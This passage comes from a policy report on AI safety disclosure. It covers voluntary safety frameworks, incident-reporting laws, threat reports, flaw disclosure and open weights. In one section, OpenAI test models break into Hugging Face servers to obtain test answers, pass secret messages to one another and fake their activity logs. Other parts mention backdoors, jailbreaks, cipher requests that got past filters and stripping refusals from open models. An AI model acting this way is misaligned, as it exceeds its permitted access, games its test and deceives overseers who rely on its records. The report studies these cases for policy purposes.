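The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided, since splitting one commitment into three can make one silent change count as three. When Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections as the unit, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

The study's main weakness is its coding. Zhu worked alone, wrote the rules and made the final decisions while knowing the hypothesis. Versions of Claude, a language model whose developer is one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of these versions agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it, mainly because the line between announced and partly announced is hard to draw. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent,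 against Zhu's 58, so the general finding doesn't depend on one reader's judgement. But no other person has independently coded the data, and eight pairs are too few to say much about what makes an account clear.

Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid changes deliberately. Announcement writers may just prefer to describe what is new. Without a comparison with other industries, it's also unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

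The simplest remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions. In May 2026, Anthropic said that version 3.3 revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers couldn't tell from that note whether the threshold had become easier or harder to reach, but they could find the new wording in the redline. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard.

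Anyone with both versions of a framework can compare them without a redline, and a language model can do much of the work. A developer's silence about changes is therefore less damaging than it once was, provided the old version is still available. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its address or version label, two of them with material changes. SB 53 requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed but may not list every change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, and a redline would satisfy that rule.

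### Whether a company gains by promising less

Publication could reduce misuse by making it harder for a developer to drop safeguards it has promised to keep. If a company removes a promised filter for biological weapons requests to save money or please customers, staff can object, journalists can report it, and the Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53.

One objection to holding companies to their promises is that it gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a commitment to "consider" outside testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to outside testing before every release. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. This clause may be reasonable, but it means that a careless company's release can weaken a more careful company's commitments.

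Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a personal defence of the change. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. On this view, people had mistaken a plan for a binding promise. This is a fair reading of the text, but it weakens the case for relying on voluntary frameworks at all.

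Anthropic has replaced some of its firm promises with a public list of ambitious goals, and it will report its own progress on them. A company may set higher goals if missing them is embarrassing but not illegal. However, readers may mistake the goals for safeguards that already exist.

SB 53's fines are probably too small to have much influence on whether companies make or keep promises. If a company has a 10 percent chance of breaking a promise, and the fine is the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. That gives a company with over $500 million in revenue little reason to avoid making the promise, or to keep it if keeping it is expensive. Reputation and customers' demands are likely to matter more. Zhu's data also don't show a rush to weaken frameworks after the law took effect. Weakenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in revisions before January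 2026 and 72 percent afterwards, though there were too few revisions to measure the law's effect.

The better reply to the objection is to set a minimum standard. The EU Code partly does this by requiring a framework to be at least state of the art, so a company can't comply just by following a weak plan. Regulators would still have to decide what "state of the art" means, and companies know more about that than regulators do.

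### Critics and regulators as readers

Published frameworks also let critics compare companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. A bank choosing a supplier could use such scores, but they measure the quality of the written plan rather than how well the filters work.

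The clearest effect of publishing the frameworks so far is probably that they have served as models for legislation. GovAI traces parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules to them. Lawmakers could see what companies said was possible and require others to do something similar. Publication also gave the companies a large part in shaping their own regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues say that California still has to work out how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail will affect whether officials can use a framework to judge a safeguard or only to confirm that the company has described it.

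### Cases in which a framework changed a safeguard

The best example is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In an uplift trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 25 percent with only the internet and about 63 percent with the model's help. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, and the policy then in force required stronger protection in that case. The company released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

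Anthropic credits its policy with helping to bring about those safeguards, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. The company also calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning that a public goal made teams prioritise work that competed with commercial aims. This is plausible because the threshold and the required response were written down before the test results came in. But it is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built similar filters under a private policy.

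Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published a redline of the revision, which let outsiders see the change but didn't prevent it.

Showing that the filters reduced misuse is harder still. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that a few years without one would prove very little. Attempts to get past the filters are more common and would be easier to study, but a company that blocks a request usually can't tell whether it came from a terrorist, a student or a tester.

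Confidential disclosure has also led to stronger safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around them, including requests written in cipher and jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of question, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. The testers could act on what they learned because they had access to the system and could talk directly to its engineers, which a published summary would not have allowed.

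Companies can also restrict a model without having promised to. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it didn't plan a general release. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and Anthropic feared that wide access would increase attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Even the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so readers could not have used the policy to predict the decision or hold the company to it.

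## Reports of incidents and detected misuse

Safety frameworks deal with dangerous events in advance. Other disclosures describe events that have already happened, or how often they happen.

| | Incident notice | Threat report | Usage statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event meets a legal definition | A company catches people abusing its product and decides to publish | A fixed date, such as every six months |
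| Content | What happened, when, and how a model was involved | Who the users seemed to be, what they did and how the company responded | How often each kind of harmful use occurs and how well safeguards work |
| Recipient | An authority | The public, with technical details for some partners | The public |
| What the recipient can do | Investigate, warn others or change the rules | Look for the same people elsewhere and block them | Compare companies and see whether safeguards are improving |

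### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025):

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, materialises and causes harm;
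- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the state's form requires only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

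Like the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, this list leaves out ordinary fraud, sexual deepfakes and hacking directed by a person. It also leaves out failed attempts. If a filter stops someone who is trying to make a biological weapon, the developer doesn't have to report the attempt because no harm occurred, although its competitors might want to know what the person tried. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover such attempts either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

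The state can share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law has no provision for sharing it with other developers or likely victims, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. A company with the same weakness may learn nothing about the incident until the state publishes its annual summary, which will be anonymised and may be too general to help.

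Europe's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 tells providers of the most powerful models to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice turns this into deadlines:

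| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) states that the report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

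A large fraud could count as serious harm to property under these rules, and a sexual deepfake might count as a breach of fundamental rights. Small scams would probably not be serious enough to report, though Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A developer may also never learn that its model was involved. For example, a bank that loses money to a fake email seldom knows which chatbot wrote it.

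Some reporting systems also collect near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. Reports of near misses are useful against misuse because a blocked attempt can reveal a method before it works. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and three of its four reporting triggers don't require harm to have occurred, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

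### The Hugging Face and Claude break-ins

Two sets of break-ins by AI models, disclosed in July 2026, are a fair test of whether these rules would bring a serious AI intrusion to light. Both were malfunctions, but a criminal using the same models could have done similar damage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to find the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had given them. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days. Anthropic's Claude models entered three companies' systems during security tests.

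The Hugging Face case developed over three months:

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **July:** the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
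- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had taken ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.
- **Late August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

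At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The attack caused no known injuries and apparently far less than $1 billion in damage. The closest fit was the deception category. After the hearing, METR published findings that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply, but the deception would still have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Claude break-ins either.

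In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends partly on which model caused the damage. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI says the damage was mainly caused by an internal research model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, which it distinguished from the unreleased model, was also involved, and this strengthens the case that a report was due. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the company did file a report. OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, though it was in contact with the AI Office about it. The AI Office has since been looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic,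 according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Other American laws require little additional reporting of AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A model that steals source code or test answers might trigger neither rule.

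Most of what the public knows therefore came from voluntary disclosure, and the companies set its limits. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed unusual activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

Even so, people acted on what they learned. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In November, California's Attorney General sued the company, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

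### What companies say about the users they ban

Threat reports cover the human misuse that incident laws mostly omit. They are voluntary, and each company chooses the cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes two influence campaigns. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. In the other, accounts that appeared to be in Iran used seven invented journalists to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

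The report gives other platforms and journalists something to look for, but it doesn't name the outlets, so their readers can't tell which articles came from the campaign. OpenAI may have warned the editors privately. OpenAI's two previous 2026 reports in this series also covered influence campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a fake expert institute that seemed to have reached only small audiences. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which had posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

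Anthropic's September 2026 report focuses more on hacking done with Claude's help. Google sees more because its threat intelligence group also investigates attacks on victims' networks. In November 2025 it reported that Russian government hackers had used malware against Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have found that case in its own account records. In February 2026 Google reported another piece of malware, HONESTCUE, that requested code from Google's own Gemini model during an attack.

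These reports are most useful to specialists who can search their own systems for the same behaviour. They are less useful for judging how common misuse is or whether a company's response worked.

### From a ban to an actor who has stopped

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to steal and to write the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000.

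When Anthropic discovered the operation, it banned the accounts. It then built a classifier, an automated filter trained to recognise this kind of activity, and shared technical indicators of the attack with the authorities and other partners. These indicators are traces that an attacker leaves, such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file. Partners can search their records for them and block the address or file.

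The report shows that Anthropic closed the accounts, but not that the criminal stopped. It didn't name the person, announce an arrest, or say whether any partner had found a match. An attacker can also rent a new address in minutes. Better evidence would be an arrest, a fall in attacks using the same methods, or a partner's report that it had blocked the same person elsewhere.

There is some evidence that users carry on after being banned or refused help. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operatives in the Latin American campaign used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Much of that campaign's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Losing ChatGPT would slow the operatives' work but not dissolve the organisation. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement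 plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

In the most serious known example, OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 whose conversations described gun violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban. Nobody can know whether telling the police would have prevented the attack, but the police, unlike OpenAI, could have acted outside ChatGPT.

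Companies could publish how many banned users they later caught using new accounts. That figure would measure part of this problem, but it would not include people who switched to another company's model or to one running on their own computer.

### Why published cases can mislead

A company can report only the misuse it detects, and it reports only some of that:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

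Suppose Company A has 1,000 abusive operations on its service, detects 10 percent of them and publishes 10 percent of those it detects, for a total of 10 published cases. Company B has 200 abusive operations, detects 50 percent and publishes 20 percent of those, for a total of 20. Judging by published cases, Company B appears to have twice as much abuse as Company A, although it actually has one-fifth as much.

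Companies are also more likely to report some types of misuse than others. An influence campaign run by a foreign government is newsworthy and may be easy to recognise once an analyst sees the instructions given to the model. A man who makes one sexual image of a former girlfriend leaves less of a pattern, and a company has little reason to write a case study about him. Companies may also withhold cases to protect a police investigation or avoid revealing how they detect abuse.

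If a company reports more cases than it did last year, the cause may be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Readers would need regular figures, collected the same way each time, to begin to tell these apart.

### Regular statistics on harmful use

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish such figures, as social media companies already do. For each category of harmful output, a company would:

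1. define the harm and explain how it detects it;
2. report how often it occurred during the period;
3. describe how it enforces its rules, if the output broke them, and analyse whether enforcement works;
4. describe its safeguards and analyse whether they work.

The proposal covers misuse, in which people use AI to harm others, and two harms that are not misuse: users relying on false answers, and harmful content that nobody requested. For open models, Narayanan and Kapoor would place the duty to report on the cloud services that run them, since nobody can count how people use the models on their own computers.

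Companies wouldn't have to read every conversation. If reviewers checked a random sample of 100,000 and found 30 that sought help with fraud, the estimated rate would be 0.03 percent. The 95 percent margin of error would be about

1.96 × √30 ≈ 11 conversations

so the true rate would probably be between 19 and 41 per 100,000. That is precise enough to notice if the rate doubled. It would still miss requests that look innocent, such as the fake dating service's advertisements.

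Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object to reporting misuse because of the cost, the risk to their reputations and the loss of commercially valuable data. They replied that software can do much of the sorting and that many companies already employ moderators. But because companies differ in how hard they look for abuse, their figures would be hard to compare unless an auditor or a common standard settled how they all counted.

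No major AI company appears to have met the whole proposal. Every six months, Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and reports of child sexual abuse material. These cover part of the proposal's section on enforcement, but a count of bans doesn't show how often each kind of misuse occurs or how much Anthropic misses. OpenAI also publishes the number of reports it sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. It sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. The rise doesn't measure the growth in abuse, because OpenAI had also gained users, allowed image uploads in more products and expanded its capacity to review reports.

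Companies could probably produce the missing figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. These conversations aren't misuse, but a company that can estimate how often one rare and sensitive subject comes up could try to do the same for fraud or sexual deepfakes.

### Abuse that outsiders are discouraged from reporting

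Outsiders sometimes find a flaw in an AI system before the vendor does. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of such flaws. They found that 36 percent had no public reporting channel, 40 percent ran a bug bounty, and only 18 percent mentioned AI-specific problems.

Among the policies that did, the researchers counted how often each type of flaw was eligible:

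| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, or hidden instructions that hijack a model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property, and much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, which matter more for misuse. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense for ordinary software security, where the user is the person to protect, but not when the user wants instructions for hurting someone else.

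Vendors may address an excluded problem in other ways. Google has a separate channel for abuse, Anthropic has offered rewards for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of questions, and some vendors accept reports without paying for them. The counts are also small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. But Piao and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws.

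### What breach-notification laws did to identity theft

No study has measured whether AI incident reports reduce misuse. The nearest parallel is a study of laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. As with AI misuse, the offender is outside the company that discloses the incident.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, published by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti in 2011, uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to measure identity theft. American states adopted disclosure laws in different years, so the paper compares changes in identity theft in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet. It adjusts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

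Suppose two states each begin with 1,000 thefts. One adopts a law, and its thefts rise to 1,033, while thefts in the other rise to 1,100. If the first state would also have had 1,100 thefts without the law, it had about 93.9 percent of that number (1,033 / 1,100), so the law's estimated effect is a 6.1 percent reduction.

The study estimated that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The laws could have done this by prompting people who received a notice to close accounts or watch for fraud, and by giving companies a reason to protect their data better so that they could avoid sending notices.

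The estimate is uncertain. Many victims never complain to the Commission, and many don't know how the thief got their details. A notice may also prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the law look less effective than it was. National companies often notify customers in every state, which makes it harder to compare states with and without the law. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Economists have since shown that this method can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

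The result is still encouraging because it suggests that disclosure can modestly reduce a crime even when the criminals ignore the disclosure. But a breach notice goes to the person at risk, who can act on it right away. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office, and those under the EU code go to regulators. Neither generally requires developers to warn the targets of misuse.

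## How disclosure can help attackers

Disclosing the weights of a powerful model or the details of an unpatched software flaw can give attackers a real advantage, whereas a data breach notice contains little that criminals can use.

### When publication favours defenders

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out a framework for comparing what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. The answer depends mainly on three things:

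- **Who lacks the knowledge.** Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or heard about it from one another. Defenders may also know already, especially if they work for a large technology company.
- **Who can use it faster.** Some information is ready to use, while some is useless without money, equipment and years of training.
- **Whether the weakness has a fix.** A warning helps only if people can do something about it, and a fix has to reach everyone who needs it.

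Disclosure most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a ready-made program that exploits a software flaw extends this zone to beginners, while a general description of the flaw mostly helps people who could write the program themselves.

Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because attackers can often find the flaws on their own, the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Research on making a biological virus may help attackers much more than defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine.

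Misuse of AI often exploits social habits rather than flaws in computer code. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. No software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice, and that trust is useful most of the time.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, borrowing the idea of staged disclosure from computer security. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides of the debate relied too heavily on the comparison with software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

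### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor first and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a patch before they publish the details.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on 14 honeypots, which are computers that have no legitimate users and are set up to attract attackers. They recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some flaws were secret, some were public without a patch, and others were public with one. Several changed status during the study, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after the change.

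After adjusting for lasting differences between flaws, researchers estimated that publishing a secret flaw led to about 0.11 more attacks per machine per day, and that releasing a patch for a public flaw added another 0.17. A patch can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when the vendor had released a patch, compared with 40 days when it had not.

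The results were more favorable to patching once the researchers also accounted for the passage of time. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then declined, probably as users installed the patch.

These estimates are fragile. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and honeypots can't show how often criminals target a particular organisation. One of the study's simpler comparisons put the average effect of publication at 0.74 extra attacks per day, but it appears to count a fall of 1.96 in one period as a rise. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about 0.25.

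Later work suggests that publication affects the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure made attacks start earlier but left the total number unchanged. The effect was larger when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy periods. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* examined security alerts for 960 clients of an American company and found a slight fall in the number of attacks. But an early attack can do more damage because fewer people have installed the patch, so it still makes sense to warn the vendor first.

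### Software flaws since AI began finding them

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new entries in the main public catalogue of these flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

Some of the increase came from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't use the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the 13 companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4 percent.

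A lower share does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws one year and 14 of 2,800 the next, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent while the number stays the same. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws had not changed. This is encouraging because it means that publishing many more flaws did not lead attackers to exploit more of them, at least in the first few months.

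The companies also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But the comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic chose which companies took part, and evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually emerges months later, which makes a one-month comparison unreliable. Mosk found a similar fall over three months when comparing the companies with large firms outside China, so the result doesn't depend only on the Chinese group.

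Researchers disagree about whether attackers are getting faster at exploiting disclosed flaws. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no such trend, with a median of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But they counted only flaws that a US government catalogue listed as exploited within 90 days, so their measure leaves out the slow cases that could produce a median of 771 days.

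The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure also shows no steady trend. It rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 28.96 percent in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026), then fell to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). None of these figures measures how much AI has contributed.

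Unfixed flaws may be the larger danger. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent in programmes that selected their reports carefully. If the finders published the rest after the usual 90 days, attackers would get a long list of flaws they could still exploit.

### Open weights, data and pipeline

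Disclosing a software flaw can help defenders because they can usually fix it and distribute the fix. Zingg and colleagues argue that neither step works well for language models. They separately consider the effects of publishing a model's weights, its training data and its pipeline (the code and documentation for building the model).

| Published part | How it can help defenders | How it can help attackers |
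|---|---|---|
| Weights | Researchers can study why safeguards fail and scan the model for weaknesses | Anyone can remove the trained refusals and run the model without monitoring |
| Training data | Outsiders can search for illegal or hazardous material | Gaps in the safety training suggest where refusals will be weak |
| Pipeline | Reviewers can find malicious code and check how the developer planned to filter data | Someone who wants to plant harmful training data can design it to pass the filters |

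Releasing a model's weights probably affects misuse most, because they are the trained model, ready to run. The training data and pipeline are far less useful to a scammer, who is unlikely to have the computing power to train a large model.

#### Why outsiders can't match weights to data

Anyone can check a well-documented open-source program by building it from the published code and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the distributed version. Language models cannot be checked this way, because repeating the training would not reproduce the weights.

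A dishonest developer could publish clean data but release weights trained on something else. The model might then contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger phrase. Even publishing the real training data might not expose the backdoor, since a few poisoned documents among billions can be enough to create one.

Researchers have proposed technical remedies. One method lets an outsider verify the training of models with about a billion weights, but it is too inefficient for the largest models. Another method runs the training inside protected hardware that signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, this method has worked only for small models and for further training of existing ones.

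#### Why a model is hard to patch

Programmers can often repair software by changing a few lines of code, but they can't remove a dangerous ability from a language model this way. Developers can train the model further to suppress the ability, but this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the problem. Retraining from the beginning is more dependable but very expensive, and even a carefully trained model can produce harmful answers.

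If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can at least add a filter or replace the model for everyone at once. Once the weights are public, the developer has no reliable way to update or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

People who misuse models also have no reason to update them. A business has an incentive to patch its web server because it is at risk if it doesn't, but someone using a jailbroken model to plan an attack puts other people at risk and would prefer to keep the weakness. Even if millions of honest users switched to a safer version, that person's copy would be just as dangerous, because safeguards in a released model work only as long as its user wants to keep them.

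Models without safeguards are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face by tracing which models and datasets they came from. In a random sample of 84, none had effective safeguards when tested. The study also found 52 web applications that used such models, including some that offered sexual role-play or help with malicious code.

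Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but this doesn't show how many people misused them. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. It is a base model that never had safeguards, and developers commonly build their own products on such models.

### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open weights point out that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models came from experiments on open ones. Developers of closed models have used those findings to improve their safeguards. Independent researchers can study an open model without asking permission, and may find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss or have commercial reasons to play down.

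Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. A hospital or a small country can keep running a downloaded model even if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. Zingg and colleagues mention that American export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Users can also adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect.

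Project Glasswing illustrates a drawback of restricting access. Anthropic gave the model to companies it chose. Defenders outside that group, including independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, did not get it and had to rely on weaker tools. Mosk found that independent researchers who had specialised in the participating companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and moved much of their work elsewhere.

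Secrecy may also delay attackers only briefly. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 came out with open weights four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3 developed complete software attacks in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

These are good arguments, but they don't all support immediate release. A developer can give outside researchers access to a model without publishing its weights, though the developer then decides who gets access. Four months is long enough to repair many software flaws, so a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness about jailbreaks currently favours attackers, because developers lack a reliable way to patch models and attackers can keep the old version. They don't recommend one level of openness for every model,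 and they say better tools could change the balance.

The benefits of independence are harder to replace, because only having the weights guarantees that users can keep running the model, including users who misuse it.

### Sexual deepfakes and the choices of developers

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, examined how developers' decisions affected the production of sexual deepfakes, beginning with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released one of them, DALL-E 2, in April but kept the weights on its own servers. It removed sexual images from the training data, filtered requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. Some people got around these safeguards, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the model to make sexual images of real people on a large scale.

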